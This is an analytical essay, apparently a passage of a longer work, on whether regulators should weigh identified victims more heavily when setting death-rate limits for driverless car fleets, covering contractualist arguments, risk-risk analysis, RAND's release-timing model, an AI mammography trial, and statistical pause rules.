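Philosophers disagree about whether giving identified victims extra weight is a mistake. Most defenders of extra weight appeal more to how much danger a person is in than to whether anyone knows the person's name. Their arguments give a regulator no reason to set a stricter limit for a driverless fleet that makes everyone safer. Better reasons for strictness are that causing a death may be worse than failing to prevent one, and that a new technology may shift risk onto particular groups. Both reasons would apply even if nobody learned who the victims were.

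### Does it matter who the victim is?

In 2009 the philosophers Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler considered how to spend a limited budget on AIDS in Africa, where prevention might save more lives than treating people who were already ill. Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, quotes their view that "statistical lives saved are just as real as identified lives saved". The argument for equal weight goes roughly like this:

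1. Every statistical death is eventually the death of some particular person.
2. That person loses as much as an identified victim would.
3. Knowing beforehand who will die does not change how much they lose.
4. An agency should therefore save the larger number, whether or not it knows who they are.

Żuradzki supports the third step by asking what it takes to identify someone. In Small and Loewenstein's study, students gave more to a person they knew only by a number. It is hard to see why a public official should favor somebody because of a number, a surname or a genotype.

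Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021) retells a case by Michael Otsuka, a contributor to Cohen, Daniels and Eyal's *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*. A government must stop a comet that carries a deadly pathogen, and it has two methods. With the first, Bob Johnson of Florida will lose a leg. The second will spread dust over California and kill exactly one of its 40 million residents, someone with a rare genetic predisposition whom nobody can identify in time. Each Californian's risk is tiny, like the risk of crossing a road. Otsuka still thinks the government should choose the first method, because the second is certain to kill somebody and that death is no less bad for being anonymous.

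The claim that every statistical death is the death of a particular person is weaker when the deaths are prevented. Żuradzki points out that after a mass vaccination there may be no fact about who would have died without it. The same could be true of the 9.6 people whom the fleet in the billion-mile example saves each year, since small differences in timing determine who gets hit.

Philosopher Caspar Hare's *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (2012) defends giving identified people more weight. Suppose that, without help, Alice will die and so will one of four other women. A rescuer can either save Alice or protect all four. If there is no fact about which of the four would have died, protecting them only raises each woman's chance of survival from 75% to 100%. Hare thinks it is better to do something very good for one person than something fairly good for four, so the rescuer should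 save Alice.

But Hare also holds that two statistical people have a stronger claim to help than one identified person. His preference for identified people therefore matters mainly when the numbers on each side are equal. It would not count against a fleet that replaces 12 deaths with 2.4.

### Should the person in most danger come first?

T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, offers a more ambitious defense. It permits an act only if the act is allowed by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection is considered separately, so small objections never add up to a large one. In an example from *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018), it is right to save one woman's life instead of curing any number of mild headaches.

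Contractualists disagree about whether to judge people's objections by their chances beforehand (ex ante) or by what actually happened to them (ex post). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who benefits from cars all his life until a blameless driver kills him. Ex post, he would have been better off if nobody had been allowed to drive. If that objection counts, contractualism must prohibit driving and almost everything else that might kill someone. Ex ante, the benefits were probably worth the small risk to him, so he has no reasonable objection.

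Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view. In one of his cases, which Rüger describes, a virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of these vaccines:

| Vaccine | Result | Strongest objection ex ante | Strongest objection ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every child lives but loses the use of one leg | A paralyzed leg | A paralyzed leg |
| B | Each child has a 0.1% chance of dying and is otherwise healthy | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
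| C | 1,000 known children die and the rest are healthy | Certain death | Death |

Someone who reasons ex post will choose A, because both of the others lead to deaths. Frick prefers B to A, and A to C. Rüger illustrates the preference for B over A by scoring full health at 10, life with a paralyzed leg at 8 and death at 0. For each child, B is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 and A is worth 8, so a parent who cared only about their own child would choose B. About 1,000 children will die with either B or C, but only C requires a doctor to tell particular families that their child has no chance.

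Frick uses the same reasoning to put identified people first. A miner called Jones is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The money could instead make the mine safer for 100 other miners, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% and saving two lives on average. The argument for rescuing Jones is:

1. Compare people's objections one at a time, without adding them up.
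2. Measure each objection by the harm a person faces, multiplied by its probability beforehand.
3. Without the rescue, Jones will certainly die. Without the safety work, each other miner misses only a 2-point cut in risk.
4. Jones has the strongest objection, so the company should rescue him.

This favors rescue over prevention even when prevention would save more people. If there were 1,000 other miners, rescuing Jones would lead to 20 deaths among them on average. Frick accepts that his view "goes too far" here and would let the much greater loss of life override it. Rüger objects that a theory explains little if its defenders turn to utilitarianism whenever it gives an unwelcome answer. Still, someone can consistently care about both the total number of deaths and how much danger each person is in. But Frick's theory then no longer determines how many statistical lives one rescue is worth.

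Rüger raises a more damaging objection. Suppose doctors test all the children and discover that a vaccine will fail for exactly 1,000 of them, but a computer crash destroys the list of names. As far as anyone knows, each child again has a 0.1% chance of dying. Frick's view therefore permits the vaccine, but would have prohibited it if the list had survived, even though the same children die either way.

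Steuwer avoids this result by measuring people's objections by the danger they are really in, not by what officials know. The 1,000 children then have a full objection to the vaccine whether or not anyone can name them, and so does the Californian with the genetic predisposition. But if a roulette wheel picked the Californian at random after the government's decision, nobody would be doomed beforehand, and Steuwer would let the government take the risk, while Otsuka would still sacrifice Bob Johnson's leg.

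*Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012), by Norman Daniels, gives a different reason to care about concentrated danger. According to Żuradzki, Daniels thinks fairness requires helping the people whose chances are worst. On this view, Alice comes first because she will certainly die without help, whereas each of the other four women has a 75% chance of living. Hare replies that a chance of survival is worth little in itself, because someone who dies is hardly better off for having had good odds.

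Żuradzki adds a case in which fairness about chances seems to favor the unidentified. Five men are about to die, and a rescuer can save only one, either Anthony or one of the other four selected by chance. Saving Anthony leaves the other four with no hope, while the alternative gives each of them a 25% chance of survival. Reasonable people can disagree about such cases, as the title of Daniels's paper suggests. But their disagreement is about how to distribute risk, and it does not support caring more about someone because of a photograph.

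### Who is in danger when a regulator sets a limit?

When a regulator sets a limit for a driverless fleet, usually nobody is in Jones's position. Suppose 100,000 people share the roads in the billion-mile example and all face the same risk. Each person's chance of dying in a crash that year is 12 in 100,000 with human drivers and 2.4 in 100,000 with the fleet.

The rival theories now all favour the fleet. Anyone who gives all deaths equal weight will prefer 2.4 deaths to 12. On the ex ante view, the fleet makes each person safer, so people could object only to a ban, which would leave them in greater danger. On the ex post view, somebody dies with or without the fleet, so the strongest objections on each side are equal, and Scanlon lets the numbers decide in such cases. In *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016), Hare gives the general advice to "do what is expectedly best for everybody". Concentrated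 risk is therefore no reason for a stricter limit here.

A fatal crash does not change this. Schelling's six-year-old and Jones were alive and money could help them, whereas someone a robotaxi has killed can no longer be saved. A stricter limit can protect only future victims, who are as unknown as the people the fleet would save. The death may reveal a defect in the software, but a near miss could reveal the same defect.

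The company may still owe her family compensation. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why the victims of a permitted risk should be compensated. If that is right, a person's chances beforehand cannot be all that matters, since most people would think it unjust to leave the family with nothing. But the company can compensate them without the regulator lowering the acceptable death rate.

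### A car that fails to see wheelchairs

The theories come apart again when risk is unequal. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 people use wheelchairs, and the fleet's software often fails to recognize them. The following numbers are invented, but they keep the same totals of 12 and 2.4 deaths:

| | Wheelchair users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Yearly deaths with human drivers | 0.12 | 11.88 |
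| Yearly deaths with the fleet | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Each person's risk with human drivers | 12 in 100,000 | 12 in 100,000 |
| Each person's risk with the fleet | 100 in 100,000 | 1.4 in 100,000 |

If the only choice is between this fleet and human drivers, giving every death equal weight still favors the fleet. Ex ante contractualism favors a ban, because it compares the objections each individual could raise based on their own risk. The fleet raises a wheelchair user's risk by 88 in 100,000, while a ban denies everyone else a reduction of about 10.6 in 100,000, so the wheelchair user's objection is about eight times as strong as anyone else's.

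Frick's exception for a much greater loss of life might still apply, because the fleet prevents about 12 deaths among other people for each one it adds among wheelchair users. He rejected a ratio of 20 to 1 in the mine and accepted 2 to 1, so his theory gives no clear answer for a ratio between them. I think the objection is strong enough to justify keeping the fleet away from pedestrians until the company improves its software, if the repair is likely to be quick. If it would take many years, the lives lost in the meantime would be much harder to justify.

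Wheelchair users are not identified victims in this case. Nobody knows which of them a car will hit, and each has a 0.1% chance of dying in a crash during the year. Their objection is that the fleet makes them much less safe for other people's benefit, and it would be just as strong if no newspaper ever printed a victim's name.

Suppose instead that the company has never tested its cars around wheelchairs. As far as the regulator knows, everyone faces the same risk, so a regulator following a theory that relies on its knowledge will approve the fleet. Żuradzki sees a similar problem with genetic testing, because on Frick's view, whether a vaccine is permissible can depend on how expensive the test is. A company could then improve its moral position by not checking whom its cars endanger. Steuwer's version removes this incentive, because wheelchair users are in greater danger whether or not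 anyone has measured it. Regulators who agree should require companies to test how well their cars detect different kinds of people before approval.

Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risks they have to live with. This seems right for wheelchair users. Even those the cars never hit would have to cross the road every day knowing that the cars were less likely to detect them.

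### Is causing a death worse than failing to prevent one?

Many people believe that killing is worse than letting someone die. If they are right, the 2.4 deaths that the fleet causes may count for more than the deaths that a regulator fails to prevent by banning it. The fleet would then need to be safer than human drivers by a clear margin. This argument doesn't depend on whether the victims are identified, since firing a gun into a crowd is wrong whoever the bullet hits.

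In *Rich and Poor*, the philosopher Peter Singer starts from the conclusion that the difference between killing and allowing to die is "of no intrinsic ethical significance" and applies it to deaths from poverty. If he is right, a regulator should simply compare the total number of deaths under each option. But his view also implies that people who fail to give to charity are much closer to killers than most of us believe, so many readers will want a reply that doesn't depend on it.

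A better reply is that the distinction does not help a regulator choose between two kinds of driver. Governments license human drivers and build the roads they use, so officials are permitting deaths in either case. If approving the fleet makes them responsible for its 2.4 deaths, approving human drivers makes them responsible for the 12. The distinction matters more to the company, which puts the cars on the road and has a duty not to injure people with them.

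The duty not to cause death cannot be absolute either. In *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011), the legal scholar Barbara Fried argues that a ban on imposing any risk of serious harm would rule out all action, and that society can regulate ordinary risky conduct only through trade-offs in which "the numbers count".

The duty may be stricter once a particular person is in front of the car. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two policies from the philosopher Frances Kamm. One lets ambulances speed when this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. The other forbids ambulance drivers from braking for a pedestrian whenever the delay would kill the five patients inside. Many people accept the speeding policy but not the ban on braking, although the numbers are the same. A regulator could likewise approve a fleet that is expected to kill 2.4 people a year, while prohibiting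 software that deliberately runs someone over to save others. The prohibition restricts how the cars may behave in an emergency, but it doesn't imply a lower overall death rate.

### Does saving lives excuse bad driving?

Koopman, the safety engineer who estimated how safely unimpaired people drive, believes a positive risk balance is necessary but not sufficient. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine automated cars that cut pedestrian deaths by 90% but cause all the remaining deaths by rolling through stop signs. A person who killed someone that way would be negligent, meaning they had failed to take the care an ordinarily prudent person would. Years of safe driving would not excuse that negligence. Koopman and Widen think a computer driver should meet the same standard.

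They are right that the company should answer for those deaths, but that doesn't mean the cars should be banned. Where human drivers would have killed 100 pedestrians, the automated cars kill 10, so a ban would lead to 90 more deaths. Many of the 100 deaths would also involve negligence, so a ban would not reduce careless driving either. Since software that ignores stop signs is probably easy to correct, the regulator can demand a repair, and someone who cared only about the number of deaths would demand it too. The two approaches conflict only when a fault is hard to repair. A ban would then mean accepting about ten deaths caused by human drivers for each death the cars would have caused, just because a person is to blame.

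Koopman and Widen's case against risk transfer is stronger. In another example of theirs, automated cars halve total deaths, but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubts that people would accept a vehicle that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. A 2020 European Commission ethics report goes further and recommends that no category of road user should face more risk than before, even if total harm falls.

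Part of their argument is that the public will object. That matters to a company that wants to stay in business, but it doesn't show that the objection is justified. Blocking Goodall's vehicle would leave 1,000 occupants to die so that 100 pedestrians could live. Most people are occupants on some days and pedestrians on others. If everyone rode and walked equally often, the vehicle would make everyone safer, and nobody would have reason to object beforehand.

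This reply fails for people who bear the risk and get none of the benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who rejects modern technology, lives under a flight path and is killed by falling debris. Even before the accident, he could object that air travel endangers him without benefiting him. Contractualists may answer that he benefits from a general freedom to pursue one's own way of life, which includes imposing small risks on others. That answer might justify a tiny risk from an airplane, but it is much less convincing for a wheelchair user whose risk of death rises eightfold, especially if the company could have prevented the increase.

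Risk can also shift from richer people to poorer ones. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey expects wealthier people to own the first driverless cars. If manufacturers program these cars to protect their occupants above all, people in ordinary cars will face more of the remaining danger. In one of his cases, a driverless car with one occupant meets a bus in its lane on a cliff road. If the car continues, the bus has about a 90% chance of going over the cliff, killing 31 people. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its occupant has about a 10% chance of dying. Driving into the wall is both fairer and likely to kill fewer people, so the case doesn't show how many extra deaths fairness would justify.

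Berkey cites evidence that most consumers would rather buy a car that puts its occupants first. But people may be more generous when the risk to themselves is small. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked 1,807 Germans to position a driverless car between two other road users. Driving in the middle minimized the chance of a crash, and any crash would kill everyone involved. On average, participants moved the car away from a vehicle carrying several people and toward one carrying a single person. They did so even when they imagined being inside the driverless car, although leaving the middle raised their own risk of dying.

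The European recommendation is still too strict if officials apply it to every group. Any population contains thousands of overlapping groups, and even an excellent fleet will slightly increase the risk for some of them. A limit on large increases in risk for vulnerable groups would protect wheelchair users without letting every small increase block the fleet. Britain's draft principle against a "disproportionate" increase comes close to this. It gives regulators a reason to look closely at who is in danger, but not to demand a lower death rate from a fleet that makes every group safer.

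## What does risk-risk analysis add?

A regulator who gives every death equal weight can still fail to count some of them. Risk-risk analysis guards against this by comparing the risk that a measure reduces with the risks it creates or prolongs. It provides a strong case against waiting until driverless cars are nearly perfect before releasing them. But that case depends on how much the cars can improve in limited use and whether an early release would provoke a ban.

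### Target risks and countervailing risks

The best-known account of the method is *Risk versus Risk* (1995), a book by the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener and John Graham, the policy analyst who called badly spent safety money "statistical murder". Graham and Wiener call the danger that officials set out to reduce the target risk. A countervailing risk is the chance that the measure itself does harm. Their grid, which Rascoff and Revesz reproduce in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), sorts countervailing risks by the kind of harm and by who suffers it. The AI examples here are new:

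| Type | Harm, compared with the target risk | People affected | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | A robotaxi ban prevents robotaxi deaths, but the same road users die in crashes with human drivers |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same | A chatbot ban for minors prevents harmful conversations, but leaves some of those teenagers lonelier |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different | Uber's one-second braking delay made rear-end collisions less likely, but put pedestrians in more danger |
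| Risk transformation | Different | Different | A robotaxi that stops when unsure avoids a collision, but blocks an ambulance on its way to a patient |

The robotaxi ban is the easiest to analyze. In the billion-mile example, the target risk is the fleet's 2.4 deaths a year, and the countervailing risk is the 12 deaths that human drivers would cause over the same distance. Both are road deaths among the same people, so an official can subtract one from the other. A ban on a powerful general model is harder to analyze because it might prevent a pandemic but delay new medicines, and nobody has reliable figures for either.

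Something close to the ambulance example nearly happened during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. According to Slotkin, Waymo's cars treated dead traffic lights as four-way stops and sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation before moving on. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, so cars stood still at dark junctions with their hazard lights on. Nobody was hurt, but if one of those cars had held up an ambulance, an official who counted only collisions would not have recorded the delay.

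Risk-risk analysis can lead to a better design, as it did with airbags. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) cites official figures showing that driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. That is about 79 lives saved per death on the driver's side and about five on the passenger's side. Weakening the airbags would spare some children but save fewer adults. A "smart" airbag that adjusts to the passenger could protect both groups better, which Wiener calls a "risk-superior" option. Similarly, Uber could trade false alarms against missed pedestrians by changing the braking delay, or it could reduce both by writing software that recognized pedestrians more reliably.

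Wiener also warns that the analysis should count only the extra risk. Workers who remove asbestos may get hurt, but they might also have got hurt in another job. Similarly, if robotaxis are banned, some passengers will take a train instead of driving. Trains are safer, so the ban would cause fewer deaths than the billion-mile example implies.

### Sunstein on health-health tradeoffs

In *Health-Health Tradeoffs* (Sunstein, 1996), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that risks are neglected because citizens and officials tend to focus on one part of a complicated problem. One of the losses they overlook is what he calls "opportunity benefits". For example, careful screening of new drugs protects patients from bad ones but also delays their access to good ones. The lives that a robotaxi fleet would have saved are also opportunity benefits.

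Agencies can't investigate every side effect, so Sunstein suggests weighing three things: the harm the target risk does while officials investigate, the cost of the investigation, and the chance that it will change the decision. He admits this is circular, because an agency has to know something about a side effect to decide whether to study it. Still, some checks are quick. After a robotaxi death, officials can find out in an afternoon how many people human drivers kill over the same distance, whereas finding out how a ban would affect the industry might take years.

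Risk-risk analysis may also leave the original rule unchanged. In 1999 a federal appeals court told the US Environmental Protection Agency to consider whether ozone pollution protects people from skin cancer by blocking ultraviolet light. Rascoff and Revesz report that the agency judged the effect negligible compared with the benefits of cleaner air.

Sunstein argues that comparing lives with lives takes less information than converting everything into dollars, and that people find it easier to accept. Most people agree that a safety rule is bad if it kills more people than it saves, even if they can't agree on what a life is worth. But he thinks a simple count of lives is too crude. A rule that saves 13 children and endangers 15 elderly people may be worthwhile, and people also care whether a risk is voluntary, fairly shared or potentially catastrophic. These complications matter least for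 a risk offset, because the people and the kind of death are the same on both sides.

A more controversial idea is that expensive rules kill people by making them poorer. Sunstein describes a proposed workplace rule on air contaminants that officials expected to save eight to 13 lives a year. The White House office that reviews regulations asked whether the cost of the rule might lead to more deaths than the rule would prevent. A senator called the argument "Alice-in-Wonderland", and the office backed down after a public outcry. Sunstein wants governments to take the effect seriously, but Graham and Wiener leave it out of their method because any spending could have this effect. That seems wise for AI, since a company could otherwise present any compliance cost as a number of deaths.

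### RAND's case against waiting

The most detailed risk-risk analysis of self-driving cars is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND. It compares allowing the cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Cars that only just met these thresholds would cause 10.8, 3 and 1.2 deaths, respectively, on roads where human drivers would cause 12.

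Kalra and Groves calculated the difference with a simple model. According to their documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, the user takes these steps:

1. Describe a future without self-driving cars, including how much people drive and how safe ordinary cars become.
2. Choose when self-driving cars go on sale and how quickly they spread.
3. Choose how safe they are at first, how fast they improve, and whether cars already on the road can receive the improvements.
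4. Decide whether self-driving cars lead people to travel more.

The model then calculates annual deaths with and without self-driving cars. Kalra and Groves ran it for 500 combinations of assumptions. The 10% rule could save thousands more lives than the stricter rules over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Waiting sometimes did better over 15 years but never over 30, when its results ranged from nearly as good to more than half a million extra deaths.

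RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives this example:

| | Release in 2020 | Release in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at release | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Year the cars are nearly perfect (about 90% better) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Year they cover 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In a rough reconstruction that assumes safety and uptake both rise in a straight line and total driving stays the same, early release saves almost twice as many lives as waiting, much as in RAND's example. Only about 7% of those lives are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving. The rest are saved later, because people began switching to the cars 20 years sooner.

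Waiting would therefore save many more lives if it didn't slow adoption so much. Suppose the cars became 90% safer by 2035 without mass sales, and then took only 15 years to account for 80% of all miles driven. On the same straight-line assumptions, a release in 2035 would save about 94% as many lives as a release in 2020. Kalra and Groves considered such rapid improvement implausible without widespread use, because the software learns largely from driving on different roads and in different weather.

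*With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (RAND, 2016) had already taken this reasoning further. It suggested that releasing cars slightly more dangerous than human drivers might eventually save lives if the cars improved quickly enough. The first victims would then die for the benefit of later road users, and the public would probably not tolerate the plan if it learned of it.

### How the assumptions have held up

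In 2020 no American could buy a car that drove itself without supervision. Reason Foundation's *Recalibrating expectations for the true potential of automated vehicles* recalls that many companies and commentators had expected the technology far too soon. Users of Kalra and Groves's model choose the release date, so the model doesn't forecast one. But the date affects who is responsible for the deaths, because a strict threshold leads to deaths only if it holds back a car that already exists. Engineering problems caused much of the delay.

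The assumption about learning has held up less well. By June 2026 Waymo had about 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers by its own count, after driving roughly as far as all Americans together drive in 45 minutes. A company can evidently make its cars much safer than human drivers with a few thousand vehicles. However, Waymo did this on ordinary streets in a limited number of cities, and its trouble with freeway construction zones suggests that other conditions need more practice. It also learned by carrying passengers on public roads, so its record supports releasing the cars gradually more than keeping them off the road until they are nearly perfect.

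Low uptake seems to be less of a problem than the surveys suggest. Shariff and colleagues treat people's reluctance to ride in cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers as a major uncertainty in RAND's analysis. But in the straight-line version of RAND's example, self-driving cars would cover only 10% of miles after five years. By then they would be nearly 40% safer than human drivers, so more people might be willing to use them. Robotaxis also let people try the technology without buying a car.

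### What if the first deaths provoke a ban?

Kalra warned that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry, with "potentially the greatest loss of life over time". She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Her co-author Groves told Transport Topics, in *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, that the technology might be "put on ice for 20 years". Their model's documented inputs do not include a ban, but a simple example can include one.

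Suppose human drivers would cause 4,000 deaths a year on the miles concerned, about a tenth of the American total. These are the two policies:

- **Early release:** the cars average 50% fewer deaths over the first ten years, which saves 4,000 × 0.5 × 10 = 20,000 lives.
- **Waiting:** the cars save nobody for ten years. They then cause 90% fewer deaths than human drivers, which saves 3,600 lives a year.

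If there is no ban, the cars are equally safe under both policies after year ten, so early release comes out 20,000 lives ahead. Now suppose early release has a probability *q* of provoking an immediate ban that lasts until *D* years after year ten. A ban wipes out the 20,000 and also loses the 3,600 lives a year that waiting would have saved during those *D* years. The policies tie when:

(1 − *q*) × 20,000 = *q* × 3,600 × *D*

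| Chance of a ban (*q*) | Years beyond year ten at which the policies tie (*D*) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50 |
| 20% | 22 |
| 50% | 5.6 |
| 80% | 1.4 |

Early release is better than waiting if the freeze would be shorter than this, but not if it would be longer. A 20-year freeze that began immediately would end in year 20, ten years after year ten. Early release would then be better if the chance of a freeze was below about 36%.

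The answer depends heavily on how safe the first cars are. If they averaged only 10% fewer deaths over the decade, early release would save 4,000 lives instead of 20,000. With a 50% chance of a ban, the policies would tie at just 1.1 years. The risk of a backlash therefore counts most against RAND's loosest threshold, especially if the cars improve slowly.

The example favors waiting in two ways. It assumes that the ban comes before early release has saved anyone. If the ban came after five years and the cars had saved 10,000 people by then, the tie at a 50% chance would move from 5.6 years to 8.3. The example also assumes that the later cars provoke no ban, although they would still kill 400 people a year.

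After the Uber and Cruise crashes, Arizona and California stopped only the company involved, which suggests that one crash is unlikely to lead to a long ban on all self-driving cars. But the early cars in the example kill an average of 2,000 people a year, more than five a day. No one has seen how the public would react to that many deaths, even if human drivers would have killed twice as many people.

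The identifiable victim effect could enter an otherwise neutral calculation here. An official who thinks the public overreacts to identified victims should still count the people who would die because of a ban, because those deaths would be just as real. But officials could lower *q* by publishing the expected number of deaths before release, and by stopping one company's cars instead of everyone's when something goes wrong.

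They could also start small. Releasing the cars on a tenth of the miles would save only 2,000 lives in the first decade. If a ban would stop the whole technology and last 5.6 years beyond year ten, a small release is better than waiting only if the chance of a ban is below about 9%. That seems achievable for a small fleet with a good record. If the cars can't become 90% safer without some experience on the road, the choice is easier, because waiting would never make them that safe.

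### AI in breast cancer screening

Evidence from medicine is firmer because researchers can randomly assign people to groups with or without the technology. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists read one group's mammograms with support from AI, while two radiologists read each mammogram in the other group without it.

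Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Out of every 1,000 cancers, screening with AI would miss 195 instead of 262. But the number of cancers that doctors found between screenings fell by only 12%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Finding a cancer at screening helps a woman only if earlier treatment benefits her, so a clear fall in cancers found between screenings would have been better evidence of benefit.

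The two results differ because doctors detected more cancers in total in the AI group. If they found 100 cancers between screenings in the group without AI, a detection rate of 73.8% means screening had found about 282. In the AI group, 88 cancers between screenings and a rate of 80.5% mean screening had found about 363. Screening with AI thus found roughly 80 more cancers but prevented only about 12 from appearing before the next screening. Some of the others might have appeared years later, and some might never have caused harm.

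Unnecessary treatment for harmless cancers is therefore the main countervailing risk of using AI here. Wiener also lists the cancers that mammography's X-rays cause, but that risk exists with or without AI. AI also has a benefit beyond the target risk, because it gives radiologists time for other patients. In interim results, it cut their reading workload by 44%.

A health authority could insist on proof that AI reduces later cancers before allowing it. Waiting would spare some women unnecessary treatment but leave others with cancers that AI would have found early. The trial gives no sign that AI misses more cancers than two radiologists do, and AI saves a lot of work, so it is probably better to use it and keep following the women.

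### Objections to the method

Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association told Medical Xpress (2017) that RAND's analysis was "deeply speculative", because there was no accepted way to measure the safety of automated cars or compare them with human drivers. He had a point, since agreement across RAND's 500 scenarios proves little if all of them leave out something important, such as a ban or rapid learning in a small fleet.

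But a decision to wait also depends on guesses, namely that the cars will improve without more experience and that people will then adopt them quickly. The sensible response to uncertainty is to show which assumptions would change the answer, as the formula for a ban does, and then to replace guesses with measurements, as researchers have already done for injury crashes on city streets. Estimates of the lives that driverless cars might save in 2070 deserve much less confidence, and a regulator shouldn't accept a known danger today just because a model predicts that many lives will be saved decades later.

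Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, object that promoters talk about the lives self-driving cars could save to steer the discussion away from other ways of making roads safer. Comparing only early release and waiting does leave these out. If lower speed limits and better crossings cut deaths by 30% whether a person or software is driving, early release would save 14,000 lives instead of 20,000, and waiting would save 2,520 a year instead of 3,600. With a 50% chance of a ban, the policies would still tie at 5.6 years, but fewer lives would depend on the choice.

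A campaign against drunk driving would make more difference, because it makes only human drivers safer. If it cut the deaths they cause from 4,000 to 2,800 a year while the early cars still caused 2,000, early release would save just 8,000 lives over the decade, and the tie would move to 3.3 years. Safer human driving weakens the case for early release but doesn't remove it. A city can lower its speed limits and allow robotaxis at the same time. Bailey and Erickson's objection is strongest where politicians use the promise of driverless cars as an excuse to put off improvements they could make now.

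Rascoff and Revesz argue that risk-risk analysis is biased because it counts the harmful side effects of regulation and leaves out the helpful ones. Limits on carbon monoxide from car exhausts, for example, cleaned the air and also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Strict rules for driverless cars could have helpful side effects too. If they led manufacturers to develop better automatic brakes that saved 500 people a year in ordinary cars, that would offset a quarter of the 20,000 lives in the example. Rascoff and Revesz propose correcting the method by counting both kinds of side effect.

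Their criticism is harder to answer when companies supply the analysis, since a company that opposes a rule has more reason to look for its harms than for its hidden benefits. Such suspicion is old. In *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of Graham and Wiener's book, Esty writes that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency removed "risk" from the agency's guiding principles, reportedly at the urging of environmental groups. Wiener replies that the method favors no political side. He thinks regulation has almost certainly done more good than harm overall, and he also applies the method to dams, to prison sentences and to police chases, which killed 39 people in California in 1994, including 12 bystanders.

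Even researchers outside the industry may have ties to it. When RAND published its analysis, Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a robotics company developing autonomous vehicles, and had earlier worked on Google's driverless car project. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the work, which it paid for with donations and its own income. Because RAND published the model, anyone can run it with different numbers. The judgments that most need scrutiny are those nobody can check with a model, such as the claim that rapid improvement without widespread use was implausible.

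Companies sometimes benefit from stricter rules. Sunstein notes that corn producers might support a requirement to put ethanol in gasoline, whatever its environmental risks, because they would profit from it. A robotaxi company with an excellent safety record might support a safety threshold that its rivals can't meet. A regulator should therefore require mileage and crash data from every company, have an independent party do the comparison, and publish the assumptions.

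## How can a threshold be set before the victims are known?

Before anyone gets hurt, a regulator can set a limit on how much harm to accept and decide what to do if harm exceeds it. Investigators can then study each serious case, and a fund can pay the victims, without changing the limit. Most of these procedures already exist in medicine or aviation. There is much less evidence that they would keep a limit for AI steady after a notorious death, and the public may have good reasons for wanting a say in the limit.

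### A rule for pausing

Researchers who run medical trials often agree in advance on when to stop. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Schneier quotes Slotkin's point that they stop for unexpected harm and also for overwhelming benefit, when it would be wrong to keep giving anyone a placebo. A staged release of driverless cars could work the same way. The regulator would start with a small fleet and announce how many serious crashes would pause the release and what safety record would allow the fleet to grow.

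Waymo's figures imply that human drivers have roughly 0.2 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles on the streets it serves. That is five crashes in 25 million miles, compared with an average of one for a fleet five times as safe. Suppose the regulator will pause the fleet if it has *k* such crashes within 25 million miles. If *m* is the expected number, the Poisson formula gives the chance of a pause:

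*P*(pause) = 1 − *e*⁻ᵐ × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2! + … + *m*ᵏ⁻¹/(*k* − 1)!)

| Crashes that trigger a pause (*k*) | Chance of pausing a fleet five times as safe (false alarm) | Chance of pausing a fleet no safer than human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 99% |
| 2 | 26% | 96% |
| 3 | 8% | 88% |
| 4 | 2% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 56% |

A regulator who paused after the first serious crash would stop the safer fleet nearly two times in three. Waiting for the third looks like a better compromise, though false alarms still add up. Over ten stretches of 25 million miles, the safer fleet would have about a 57% chance of at least one pause with *k* = 3, and about 17% with *k* = 4. A regulator might reasonably use three for a new fleet and four for one with a long, good record.

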